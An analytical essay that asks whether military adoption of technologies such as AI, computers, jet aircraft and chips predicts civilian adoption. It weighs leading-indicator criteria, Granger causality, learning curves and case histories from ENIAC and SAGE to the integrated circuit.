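# Does military use of AI predict civilian use?

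## What a leading indicator is and how the claim can be tested

Armed forces flew jet aircraft, navigated by satellite and ran electronic computers before civilians widely did. They now use artificial intelligence (AI), and some observers see that use as a preview of how businesses, public services and households will use it. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, draws lessons for private firms from the Pentagon's experience. Such observers are treating military use as a leading indicator, which is a measurable signal that moves before an outcome, by a fairly steady interval, and improves forecasts of it. Economists have evaluated leading indicators since the 1930s, mainly to get early warning of recessions, and much of what they learned also applies to technology.

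The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, military use today shows what civilian use will be after a predictable lag, so we can estimate roughly when civilians will adopt a technology from the date the military adopted it. In the weak form, military use only makes civilian use more likely, so it gives no date and allows many exceptions. The two forms are easy to confuse because a single vivid case, such as the jet airliner, seems to support both.

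Aviation supplied an early and unusually explicit version of the strong form. In a 1962 report for the US Air Force, R. C. Lenz plotted the top speeds of aircraft by year, and transport aircraft reached each speed some years after fighters and bombers had. *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress* (1972), a joint study by the US Defense Department, NASA and the Transportation Department, updated the chart and described a clear "lead-trend" relationship. But the lag was already growing as speeds rose. Each further gain in speed cost more, and speed mattered less to a transport aircraft than to a combat aircraft. The study nonetheless predicted that supersonic airliners such as Concorde would soon change the relationship again. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and airliners still cruise below the speed of sound, as nearly all of them did in 1972, so a forecast of airliner speeds based on the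 fighter curve would have been wrong for half a century.

### Terms and dates

A spin-off is a technology that the military developed or used first and that later passed to civilian use. The economist Vernon Ruttan gives the microwave oven, which came out of radar research, as the classic example in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). A spin-on is a technology that passes from civilian markets into military use. A dual-use technology has both military and civilian applications, whichever came first, so the label alone is not evidence that the military led. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads through most of the economy and depends on complementary inventions. Electricity is the standard example, but it fits the claim poorly because, as Ruttan notes, private firms and inventors did all of its early development.

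The lag for a given technology is a subtraction:

lag = civilian date − military date

The lag is positive when the military used a technology first and negative when civilians did. DoD-NASA-DOT recorded both kinds. The high-bypass turbofan, a large, fuel-efficient jet engine, entered service on an Air Force transport in 1968 and on the Boeing 747 in 1970, a lag of plus two years. In 1963, United Airlines began clearing cold fog by dropping crushed dry ice from light aircraft. The Air Force adopted the method in 1967, a lag of minus four years.

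The length of the military lead depends on which dates are compared, because people use "adoption" for at least four different events: funding research, announcing a programme, buying equipment and using it routinely. In an invented example, a defence ministry pays for research on planning software in 2016, announces in 2021 that its logistics staff will have it, signs a contract in 2023 and has units using it daily by 2025. Freight companies use the same software routinely from 2026. The military lead is ten years, five, three or one, depending on which military event counts as adoption.

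To test this claim, military adoption should mean routine use by military units or staff, and civilian adoption should also mean routine use. A contract for a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time) shows when the military bought the model, but doesn't prove that anyone uses it. A research grant can also serve as a signal, but a different one, with a longer lag and probably many more false alarms. Comparing the date of a military research grant with the date of a civilian mass market will make almost any technology look like a military first.

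### What an indicator has to do

In 1938 Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns described the ideal indicator of recessions and recoveries. Its record would cover half a century or longer, and it would turn before the economy by an "invariable interval", preferably six months. It would move smoothly, with swings large enough to recognise, and there would be good grounds for expecting it to behave in future as it had in the past. *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) starts from this description. Because real series fall short of it, Moore and Shiskin scored 122 of them for economic significance, quality of the statistics, fit with past business cycles, consistency of timing, smoothness and prompt publication.

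To be a leading indicator, military use of a technology must at least come before civilian use, and forecasters must be able to see it in time. Moore and Shiskin thought a data series was of little use if its figures came out five or six months late. Secrecy can delay news of a military technology for much longer. According to Ruttan, when the United States began its Corona spy satellite programme, the head of the CIA ordered that all details be passed on only by word of mouth for several months. Historians can now see such a lead, but outside forecasters could not have used it at the time.

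The lag must also be fairly steady. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, calls consistent timing "particularly important". The aviation record is weak on this point because the gap between military and civil aviation varied widely. DoD-NASA-DOT selected 51 major advances and measured the time from the first demonstration of each to its first use. The average was 3.04 years for military aviation and 5.17 for civil aviation, a gap of about two years. By period, the gap was about nine months for 1925–1940, more than four and a half years for 1941–1950, almost two and a half years for 1951–1960 and eight months for 1961–1972.

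The last of these gaps is unreliable because it rests on only three cases. Of the twelve advances dated to 1961–1972, seven had reached military aircraft and only three had reached civil aviation, after eight, zero and three years. The team averaged those three and left out the rest, whose lags were not yet known. Taking an average before the slower technologies have arrived makes the lag look too short.

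A small sample can mislead even when no data are missing. Moore and Shiskin give the example of unemployment among married men, which appeared to turn 15 months before the economy peaked. That figure was the average of only two leads, 19 and 11 months. Related series with a longer history suggested a typical lead of about four months.

A good leading indicator produces few false alarms and few misses. A false alarm is a technology that the military adopted but that never reached wide civilian use, such as supersonic flight. A miss is a technology that reached wide civilian use without the military adopting it first, such as electric power. Whoever runs the test has to define "wide" before counting. Nuclear power spread from submarines to commercial power stations but stopped expanding in the United States at the end of the 1970s, so it would count as a hit under a loose definition and a false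 alarm under a strict one.

### Granger's test

An indicator can pass all of these tests and still be useless if the civilian trend alone would have given the same forecast. Civilian computing has grown for decades, and a forecaster who extends that trend will often be right. A further test is therefore whether adding military data makes that forecast more accurate.

The economist Clive Granger turned this question into a test in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969). Forecast civilian use from its own past, then forecast it again from its own past together with the past of military use. If the second forecast has smaller errors, military use "Granger-causes" civilian use. Seth (2007), in *Granger causality*, puts the condition in a phrase: the signal's past must help "above and beyond" the past of the thing forecast. With C for civilian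 use, M for military use, t for the year and k for the number of past years considered, the equation is:

Cₜ = a₁Cₜ₋₁ + … + aₖCₜ₋ₖ + b₁Mₜ₋₁ + … + bₖMₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

The a-terms represent the civilian trend, the b-terms represent the military history, and e is whatever neither explains. The military history helps to predict civilian use if and only if at least one b differs from zero. One can also run the test in reverse, with military use as the outcome. Granger calls it feedback when each series helps to predict the other, and a technology with both spin-off and spin-on could well show it.

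Granger designed the test for series whose average and spread stay the same over time, but adoption figures for successful technologies rise. *Clive Granger* (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013) describes Udny Yule's 1926 finding that a standard significance test, which should find a false connection in 5% of cases, found one in more than 70% when applied to pairs of unrelated series that wander over time. If the test is used without accounting for this, the number of military drones could appear to predict the number of household air fryers, even if the two are unrelated.

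How often the data are collected also matters. Granger showed that if one series leads another by one period but the statistics appear only every second period, the two will seem to move together. Annual surveys would therefore hide a lead of a few months by either military or civilian use.

According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, Granger was also disappointed that most users applied the test only to data they had already used to fit the equation. He had meant it to test real forecasts. For technology, that would mean estimating the lag from earlier cases, writing down a predicted date for the next one, and waiting. Few technologies have long yearly data series for both military and civilian use, so in practice this simpler exercise often replaces the full test. Lenz's speed chart failed a similar test.

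### An invented example

Testing the weak form requires only counting. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 new technologies. The military adopts 20 of them early, and 12 of those 20 later reach wide civilian use.
 Of the other 80, 32 reach wide civilian use.

| | Reached civilians | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military adopted early | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Military did not | 32 | 48 | 80 |
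| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The base rate is how often the outcome occurs among all technologies. Here it is 44 in 100, or 44%. Among technologies with early military adoption, the rate is 12 in 20, or 60%. The signal therefore has some predictive value, and the weak form of the claim holds in this invented world.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly early military adoption predicts civilian success. Early military adoption occurred in 12 of the 44 successes (27%) and in 8 of the 56 failures (14%), so the ratio is about 1.9. A forecaster who starts from the base-rate odds of 44 to 56 and multiplies them by 1.9 gets odds of about 3 to 2, which is the same 60% as before. This is a modest increase, and a technology that looked very unlikely to reach civilians would still look unlikely after the military adopted it. For example, a 5% chance would become about 9%.

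Of the 20 signals, 8 are false alarms. Anyone in this world who watched only the armed forces would also miss 32 of the 44 technologies that went on to spread, or nearly three quarters. The absence of military adoption is even weaker evidence, since it lowers the chance of spreading only from 44% to 40%.

Even the modest push might be due to chance. If early military adoption had no connection with civilian success, 12 or more of the 20 technologies would still succeed about 9% of the time. Zarnowitz describes the same kind of check for economic indicators, whose timing scores depend mainly on how likely chance alone would be to produce such a good record. Even a hundred well-dated technologies, a large sample for this subject, would not settle the question.

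### Famous inventions and common causes

Suppose a writer in the invented world wants to show how much civilians owe to the armed forces, and lists the 12 technologies that the military adopted early and civilians adopted later. Every case fits, but the list would be the same whether the military had adopted 15 technologies or 500, and whether civilians had adopted 32 others without it or 3,000. This is selection by success, which means choosing cases because they turned out a certain way. Such cases can't show how often things turn out that way. Testing the claim also requires the three cells of the table that the list leaves out.

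The real lists partly fit this pattern. The DoD-NASA-DOT study began with a request to show the flow of military technology that had made American civil air transport dominant, and the team then chose the advances it judged most significant. Ruttan examines six general-purpose technologies (aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries) and argues that each would have reached commercial use much later without military research and purchasing. That may well be right about these six, but it doesn't show how often military technologies succeed in general. *Review article*, an assessment of Ruttan's book on the subject, found the research behind it "too casual to support the conclusions drawn".

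Ruttan also concluded that the armed forces were unlikely to be an important source of the next general-purpose technologies, because defence purchasing had shrunk, contractors had merged and the forces had turned to shorter-term needs. If so, the indicator fails the last of Mitchell and Burns's conditions, that it behave in the future as it did in the past.

Even a complete table would not rule out a common cause, meaning a third factor, such as cheaper chips, that drives both military and civilian adoption. Suppose a sensor costs $80,000 today and its price halves every two years. An army will pay $80,000 for it, but companies will pay only $10,000. The army buys now, and the companies buy six years later, after three halvings. The military lead is real and perfectly regular, but nothing has passed from the army to the companies, which would have bought the sensor in the same year even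 if the army never had.

Granger warned that the test can show a causal link that does not exist when the analyst leaves out a third series that drives the other two. Including that series can reverse the result.

Whether military use helps cause civilian use or only shares a cause with it matters somewhat less to a forecaster than to a government deciding whether to pay for military research in the hope of civilian benefits. A lead that comes from a common cause can still predict civilian use as long as the cause behaves as before. But a forecaster who can see the price of the sensor doesn't need to track the army's use, and the army's lead is only as stable as the price trend. If the price took three years to halve instead of two, the six-year lag would become nine. If military orders themselves bring the price down, which is the mechanism Ruttan stresses, they are among the causes of civilian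 use, and cancelling them would delay it.

### Three civilian outcomes

These tests need outcomes more specific than "civilian use." The three that matter most to people who use military AI to anticipate civilian use are autonomy, human oversight and jobs. Autonomy is how much of a task a system carries out without a person choosing or approving each step. Human oversight is a person's duty and practical ability to understand, approve, stop or answer for what a system does. The jobs outcome covers how many people work, what work they do and what they are paid.

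One signal could predict autonomy but fail to predict oversight or employment, because different things drive them. Autonomy depends heavily on what the technology can do, and armies and companies can adopt each other's technical advances. Oversight also depends on law and liability, and a hospital answers to different authorities from an infantry battalion. Employment depends on what an organisation does after it automates a task, since it may cut staff, move them to other work or do more with the same staff. A company considers wages and customers when it makes that choice, while an army's headcount also depends on budgets and the wars it expects to fight.

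Zarnowitz notes that even within a single economy, some series lead the business cycle at its peaks and lag it at its troughs, and he classifies them separately, outside the leading index. Military AI might similarly lead civilian use in what machines can do alone, but lag it on, or be irrelevant to, who must supervise them and who loses work. A test therefore needs separate dates and counts of false alarms and misses for each outcome.

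## How military spending and use lead to civilian products

Armed forces can help a civilian product arrive sooner by paying for research, buying early and in bulk, sharing designs and factories with civilian producers, letting the public use a system they built, or training people who later leave. These channels work at very different speeds, so the lag between military and civilian use depends heavily on the channel.

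| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Main obstacles | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Grants and contracts | Knowledge, laboratories, more private research | Secrecy, specialised requirements | Long, often decades |
| Large early orders | Purchases at high prices | Lower unit cost | Slow learning, export rules, buyers who ignore cost | Short or long, depending on the size of the orders and how fast costs fall |
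| Shared designs and factories | Military designs, tools and production lines | A civilian version | Specialised requirements, price | Short |
| Opening a military system | A government decision | Public access to a working system | Secrecy, disputes over who should run it | Arbitrary |
| People and firms | Skills learned in military work | New companies and local industries | Secrecy, owners with no interest in civilian markets | Short for a new company, long for an industry |

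### Research funding

The US government spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development (R&D) in 2016, 57% of all its R&D spending. This spending could easily fail to benefit civilians. Secrecy may keep the results from other firms, and if an industry has a limited number of engineers, a defence contract may take them off civilian projects, which economists call crowding out. Public money can also lead firms to spend more of their own, which is called crowding in. For example, a laboratory built for a military project can also serve civilian ones, and other firms in the industry may learn from the results.

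*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tests which effect is larger. It uses data on 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009, and on about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would be misleading because governments choose whom to fund. Even when public money has no effect on private research, it will seem to raise it if governments favour thriving industries, and to reduce it if they support struggling ones.

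To get round this, the team used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts public funding but has no other link to private research. They chose predicted defence R&D, which is a country's total defence R&D budget for the year multiplied by the share an industry could expect to receive. The total rises and falls with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. When the US budget jumped after the September 11 attacks in 2001, aerospace stood to gain far more than textiles, for reasons unrelated to new ideas in either industry.

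When government-funded R&D in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded R&D rose by about 5 to 6% the next year, which is evidence that public funding draws in private funding ("crowding in"). The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 9% around the preferred figure of 5.2%. For individual French firms, the increase was 1.2%, and the confidence interval just includes zero.

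The amount of private R&D that each dollar of public R&D generates varies widely. Moretti and colleagues calculate that, at the average levels of public and private R&D in the OECD data, an extra dollar of public R&D led to six dollars of private R&D. In US aerospace, which depends heavily on defence money, they estimate that $3.0 billion of defence R&D in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of private R&D, or 64 cents per dollar. US defence R&D grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and they estimate that this added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth across the whole economy.

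What the military asks for also matters. The US Air Force gives grants to small firms through a government-wide scheme called Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR). The Air Force's traditional competitions specify the product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares the two types of competition, using 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–2019 and had not previously won an SBIR award. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and their scores determined which firms ranked above the cutoff for an award. The paper uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. These firms should closely resemble each other, so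 a later difference between them is probably due to the award.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital by 12 percentage points, compared with an average of about 7%. It also raised the chance of a patent by 8.9 points and the chance of a further defence contract outside the grant programme by 11.4 points. Winning a traditional award had no positive effect on any of these, though it made the firm more likely to win another SBIR award. Among the traditional competitions, the less specific ones did lead to more patenting. A narrow military requirement therefore seems to hinder civilian benefits, at least for small firms. The study provides little evidence about secrecy, because the programme funds no classified projects.

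Venture capital and patents are also only indirect measures of civilian use. Anduril, one of the open programme's best-known winners, makes military hardware and software. It won an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. A company like that can attract a lot of private investment without selling anything to civilians.

Private research budgets may respond within a year, but products take much longer. Ruttan notes that most general-purpose technologies needed several decades of public or private support before they became commercially viable.

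### Large early orders

A new product is usually expensive because few people have made it before. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. The same pattern, called the learning curve or Wright's law, fits many other technologies. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, give the standard form, which we can write as:

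c = c₀ × (z ÷ z₀)^(−α)

Here z₀ is the number of units made so far, c₀ is what one unit costs now, and c is what one will cost once the total reaches z. The exponent α determines how fast costs fall. The learning rate, which is the share by which cost falls each time total production doubles, is 1 − 2^(−α). Most published learning rates lie between 5% and 40%, but those for minerals and fossil fuels are near zero over the long run.

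Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 night-vision cameras and each one now costs $10,000 to make. The learning rate is 20%, so α is about 0.32. Security firms would buy the camera in large numbers at $4,100, but nobody except the army will pay more than that. For simplicity, assume the price equals the cost.

| Cameras made so far | Cost of one camera |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 2,000 | $8,000 |
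| 4,000 | $6,400 |
| 8,000 | $5,120 |
| 16,000 | $4,096 |

The army has to buy 15,000 cameras before civilians will buy any. At 3,000 a year that takes five years, and at 7,500 a year it takes two. The learning rate matters even more. If it were 10% instead of 20%, the price would not fall to $4,100 until manufacturers had made about 353,000 cameras, and an army buying 3,000 a year would need 117 years. Someone who knew only that soldiers were using the camera could not tell which of these cases applied. Export rules make the wait longer, because a manufacturer that can't sell to foreign customers makes fewer cameras.

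The sensor in the previous section's example got cheaper by itself, while this camera gets cheaper only because the army buys it. With a real product, it is hard to tell which is happening. Lower prices raise sales, so output would rise as cost fell even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. Output also usually grows so steadily that statisticians can't separate the effects of experience from those of time passing.

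*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used American arms production in the Second World War to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. Demand depended mainly on the battlefield rather than on price, and production rose sharply and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, reached 400 units a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. The study used 152 monthly series on labour productivity, cost data on more than 500 products and price indices for ten categories of contract. It found that experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the average fall in cost. If that held for the camera, it would have become cheaper without the army, but more slowly.

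The figure of one half is an average across products that differed widely. Lafond and colleagues also cite research that found a smaller effect of experience, including a study of Liberty cargo ships that attributed most of the gains in labour productivity to extra machinery. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* found that government purchases raised productivity on wartime aircraft production lines, but mostly in plants already short of capacity. A peacetime order for a few thousand units might not strain a plant's capacity in that way.

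Military buyers may also not care much about cost. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) covers more than 4,400 rocket launches from 1960 to 2025. The cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell by 17% with each doubling of total payload during the Cold War and by about 44% afterwards. Before 1995, costs within a given family of rockets rose, and the average fell only because payloads moved to cheaper families. During the Cold War, governments used their own country's rockets whatever the price, while the private satellite companies that came later wanted cheap launches. The comparison is imperfect because later rockets were also better in other ways and many early launches were for civilian space agencies. Still, large government purchases don't necessarily make a product much cheaper.

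Wright's law forecasts costs well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the cost histories of 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. But the formula uses the total number of units made, regardless of who bought them. A military order therefore helps to predict civilian use only to the extent that it adds to that total, and a civilian order of the same size would help just as much.

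### Shared designs and factories

Civilian producers can sometimes use a military design, or the tools and factories behind it, with few changes. When James Watt needed accurately bored parts for his steam engines, he went to John Wilkinson, a cannon maker who had the only machine in England that could do the job. In the United States, the army's Springfield Armory became an important source of woodworking and metalworking machines.

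Civilian products can follow military ones quickly because most of the engineering is already done. Engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a US government research body, tested and improved every American aircraft that served in the Second World War, and most of the committee's early advances suited both civilian and military aircraft. An Air Force tanker contract later solved Boeing's problem of how to fund the development of its first jet airliner.

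A civilian product based on a military design can also inherit priorities that don't suit civilian buyers. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, for its first nuclear submarine. According to Ruttan, the decision to build a civilian reactor of the same general type at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, followed directly from the Navy's choice. By the mid-1960s the industry had stopped experimenting with alternatives, and two light-water designs had become the standard. Electricity companies had to compete with coal, so they couldn't pay as much for a reactor as a navy would for a submarine that can stay submerged for months. The two designs later ceased to be commercially viable in the United States, largely because of engineering problems and cost.

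### Opening a military system to the public

Some military systems are useful to civilians as soon as the government allows civilian use, so the length of the lag depends on the government. A public demonstration of ARPANET, the Defense Department network from which the internet grew, impressed computer and telephone companies in 1972. The department did not separate its operational military traffic from the research network until the early 1980s, and the move to private operation was not largely complete until the mid-1990s. Engineers still had technical problems to solve during those years, but disagreement over who should run the network also contributed to the delay. The opening of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, also depended on government decisions.

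An average of past lags is of little use here, because the next decision will depend on its own political circumstances. A forecaster would do better to watch for the decision itself, though even that may fail when the system is secret. Ruttan cites Cloud and Clarke, who wrote in 1999 that they could hardly find an important computer-mapping technology without some origin in work with secret military and intelligence programmes. The knowledge had reached civilians, but for years few of them could have known its source.

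### People and firms

People who learn a skill in military work can quickly take it elsewhere. In 1946, within about a year of the end of World War II, staff from a Navy unit in St. Paul, Minnesota, who had developed computers for codebreaking founded Engineering Research Associates, one of the first computer companies. Remington Rand, an office-equipment maker, later bought it, but the founders were disappointed by their new owner's lack of enthusiasm for commercial computers. The civilian product also needed a company that wanted to sell it.

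Military research can change where industries grow for decades. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which during the Second World War ran one of the largest public investments in applied research in US history. They found that this funding started clusters of technology firms across the country and increased high-tech start-ups and jobs, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. They attribute this mainly to agglomeration, in which firms and skilled workers benefit from being near one another, and to self-reinforcing growth.

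That is strong evidence that military research money can have lasting civilian effects. It is less helpful for predicting which products will result. Someone who knew in 1943 where the money was going might have guessed which places would have high-tech firms in 1970, but not what those firms would make.

### Military money and military use

Moretti and colleagues, Gross and Sampat, and Howell and colleagues all measure what happens when the military pays for research, but none of them tests whether military use predicts civilian use. Suppose a defence ministry funds an aerospace firm to develop a missile guidance system, and the firm then spends more of its own money on quieter airliner engines. This would count as crowding in, and civilians would benefit, but the military's use of the missile would not have helped anyone predict the quieter engines.

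The methods that help these studies measure causes also make them less useful to a forecaster. If a defence ministry funds a field because its experts think the field is about to advance quickly, Moretti and colleagues have to treat that as a source of bias, and their instrument is designed to remove it. A forecaster would want to keep it, since the ministry's judgement might be what makes its spending a good signal.

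The study also found no correlation between private R&D and either military wages or military purchases other than R&D, such as equipment. This doesn't rule out an effect on prices, which is how large orders are thought to lead to civilian products. The data also cover whole industries, not particular technologies.

### Ruttan's thesis and his forecast

Ruttan makes the broadest claim for military influence, arguing that defence spending drove most of the general-purpose technologies in which the United States came to lead. He emphasises procurement, the purchase of finished equipment, because it helped producers quickly learn to lower costs while new technologies were still too expensive for other buyers. Military purchases of early chips are one of his main examples. He argues that private firms could not have done the same because they can rarely raise money from investors willing to wait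 even ten years for a return.

The wartime production data partly support this. Large orders do seem to lower costs, but if experience accounts for only about half of the fall, many of these technologies would have become cheaper anyway. Ruttan's case histories can't show how much later the technologies would have reached civilians without the orders, so any estimate of the delay is a guess.

Ruttan, writing in 2006, did not expect the pattern to last. By the turn of the century, US defence procurement had fallen to less than half of its 1985 peak. In 1993 the Pentagon ended its long-standing policy of keeping rival contractors in business, and by 1996 mergers had cut the number of contractors with sales above $1 billion from fifteen to four. He expected the most important new general-purpose technologies of the early 21st century to come from molecular biology, where civilian agencies and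 private foundations had paid for most of the early research. When the American and Soviet militaries became interested in biological weapons, they had to turn to university and health-agency laboratories for expertise.

He acknowledged that such forecasts easily go wrong. If he had been writing in the mid-1970s, he said, he would have seen little commercial promise in the artificial intelligence research that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been funding since the early 1960s.

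Later evidence supports his view of the big contractors. Howell and colleagues tracked them from 1976 to 2019 and found that the quality of their innovation had declined relative to the private sector, even as their profits and assets grew. In response, the Pentagon's main innovation strategy since 2015 has been to bring in small, young companies, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the department to hold open competitions like the Air Force's. These competitions encourage firms to adapt something they are already developing for private customers. When such a firm wins a contract, the civilian technology may well have come before the military use.

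## Computers, chips and the internet

Computing is one of the strongest cases for Ruttan's thesis, because defence money paid for much of the early work on computers, microchips and the internet. It is weaker evidence that military use predicts civilian use, because the lag between the two ranges from about zero to about 25 years, depending heavily on what counts as the same technology.

### Computers

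The US Army agreed to fund ENIAC in 1943 because it needed faster ballistics calculations. *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's history of the computer industry, describes a machine with almost 18,000 vacuum tubes that filled 1,800 square feet and cost almost $800,000. ENIAC was ready for testing in November 1945, after the war had ended, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Colossus, a smaller British codebreaking machine with comparable circuits, had been running since 1943 but stayed secret until the mid-1970s. Outsiders could learn about electronic computing only from ENIAC, which was publicly dedicated in February 1946.

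Civilians had started work on electronic calculators before the war. By 1940 two engineers at National Cash Register, a maker of office machines, had built a prototype. In late 1942 the Navy took over their laboratory to build codebreaking machines, and civilian research on electronic calculators stopped there and at MIT. National Cash Register went back to office equipment after the war and entered the computer business only in 1953, when it bought a small Californian firm. The war sped up the development of the electronic computer but also diverted some of the civilians most likely to have built one, so it is hard to say how long civilians would have waited for a computer without the war.

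ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, left the University of Pennsylvania in 1946 to build a computer for sale. The first of their UNIVAC machines went to the Census Bureau, a civilian agency, in 1951, and 45 more followed. In Britain, the catering firm J. Lyons & Co. built its own computer, LEO, and in November 1951 began using it weekly to calculate the value of its bakeries' output. Both machines arrived about six years after ENIAC.

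LEO did a civilian job for a civilian firm, but its design derived from a military project. Lyons based it on EDSAC, which Maurice Wilkes had built at Cambridge University. Wilkes had modelled EDSAC on EDVAC, a computer the US Army had paid the ENIAC team to design. The EDVAC report circulated widely among scientists, while the Navy's work on codebreaking machines stayed secret.

The six-year lag is also measured between two different kinds of computer. ENIAC's operators had to set switches by hand to give it a new task, while UNIVAC was a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, as nearly all computers do today. The American armed forces first had reliable stored-program computers in 1950. SEAC, which the National Bureau of Standards built for the Air Force, began regular work that spring, and the Navy received a codebreaking computer called Atlas in December. Counting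 from 1950, the civilian lag was about a year, and EDSAC, a university's stored-program computer, was probably running before any of the military ones.

IBM, which dominated the market for punched-card machines, started making computers because of the Korean War. Its managers saw no commercial market for them, and its accounting machines were already very profitable. After the war began in 1950, Thomas Watson Jr. persuaded his father, who ran the company, that the government needed enough computers to justify building twenty. IBM first called the new machine the Defense Calculator, then renamed it the 701. It demonstrated the machine in spring 1952 and had built nineteen by 1954. Each rented for $20,000 a month, when IBM's other machines rented for about $300.

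But IBM had already begun an experimental computer at the end of 1949. It moved engineers from that project to the Defense Calculator, and the experimental machine later came out as the 702, IBM's first computer designed for business. The prospect of defence orders brought IBM into computers sooner but may also have delayed the machine that ordinary companies wanted.

Most businesses needed smaller, cheaper computers. IBM sold more than a thousand of its 650, announced in 1953, and shipped more than 12,000 of its 1401 after 1958. But IBM went ahead with the 650 partly because its Washington office promised to sell fifty to government users. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, estimates that government paid for roughly three-quarters of the computer field in the 1950s. It dates the emergence of a commercial industry independent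 of government to the early 1960s. Wide civilian use therefore came 15 to 20 years after ENIAC.

### From SAGE to SABRE

The US Air Force's air-defence system, SAGE, led to a civilian system more directly. Radar stations sent data to a computer over telephone lines, and the computer showed operators the position of each aircraft as it moved. The first of the 23 SAGE centres opened in 1958 and the last in 1963, at a total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, so SAGE was out of date as soon as it was complete.

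IBM still gained a great deal from SAGE. The company built 56 computers for the project, earned more than $500 million and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees working on it at its peak. They learned how to make a computer respond at once to information from many distant places, and how to keep a second computer running in case the first failed. An airline faces a similar problem when agents in different cities sell seats on the same flight. IBM and American Airlines drew on this experience for the SABRE reservation system, which IBM was selling by 1964, six years after the first SAGE centre opened.

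Parts of SAGE spread well beyond airlines. MIT developed magnetic-core memory, which stores data in tiny magnetised rings, for Whirlwind, the computer on which SAGE was based. Core memory remained the main form of computer memory until 1973, and MIT earned $25 million in royalties from sales outside government. An engineer at RCA, an electronics company, had explored a similar idea in 1949, so civilians might well have got core memory anyway.

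The System Development Corporation, a non-profit organisation that wrote much of SAGE's software, had also trained more than 10,000 employees by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. It did not try to match the higher salaries they were offered, because it saw training programmers for the rest of the country as part of its job.

### Chips

Researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories produced the first working transistor in December 1947 while looking for better switches and amplifiers for the telephone network. *Anteing Up*, Slomovic's (1988) history of government's role in microelectronics, reports no evidence that military demand contributed much to the invention.

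The Army Signal Corps then paid for much of the work of turning the transistor into a product. According to Ruttan, it was funding about half of Bell's transistor development by 1953, the year it underwrote a large transistor factory in Pennsylvania. The National Research Council puts the Defense Department's share of Bell's transistor research during the 1950s at about 25%, so Ruttan's figure may be for an unusually high year or cover a narrower category of work.

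The military also helped other companies learn about the transistor. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) describes a symposium at Bell in September 1951 for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 university scientists. The military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. Bell's managers had worried that the military would classify the invention, and had shown it privately to senior military researchers in 1948 partly to find out whether it would.

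AT&T had its own reason to share the transistor. The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against it in 1949, and after a 1956 settlement the company licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. Military policy therefore explains only part of the transistor's spread.

Despite this military funding, the armed forces had no clear lead in using transistors. Hearing aids with transistors were on sale by early 1953 and pocket radios by the end of 1954. The military quickly adopted the silicon transistor that Texas Instruments introduced in 1954, using it in radar and missiles. Judged by research funding alone, the military led by several years, but the gap between military and civilian routine use was close to zero.

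The integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, fits the claim much better. All three American services wanted smaller electronics in the 1950s, and each funded different approaches. The Army Signal Corps spent $26 million on "micromodules", while the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics". None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first version in 1958 without government funding, though he knew what the military wanted. Mowery compares the prospect of large military contracts to a prize. Military demand was thus a good guide to what engineers would try to achieve, though the research the military funded gave little indication of how they would do it.

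Government was also the first buyer of integrated circuits. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Private buyers were more doubtful. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use integrated circuits in its System/360 computers. Government customers bought all the integrated circuits shipped in 1962, but as production grew and prices fell, commercial demand overtook theirs. By 1978 the government share had fallen to 10%. Some of the early government demand was civilian, since NASA is a civilian agency.

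The size of the early military market for semiconductors as a whole is less certain. Ruttan writes that defence and related purchases made up almost 80% of sales as late as 1960. Slomovic reproduces government figures that put the federal share at 48% that year, its highest level between 1955 and 1977.

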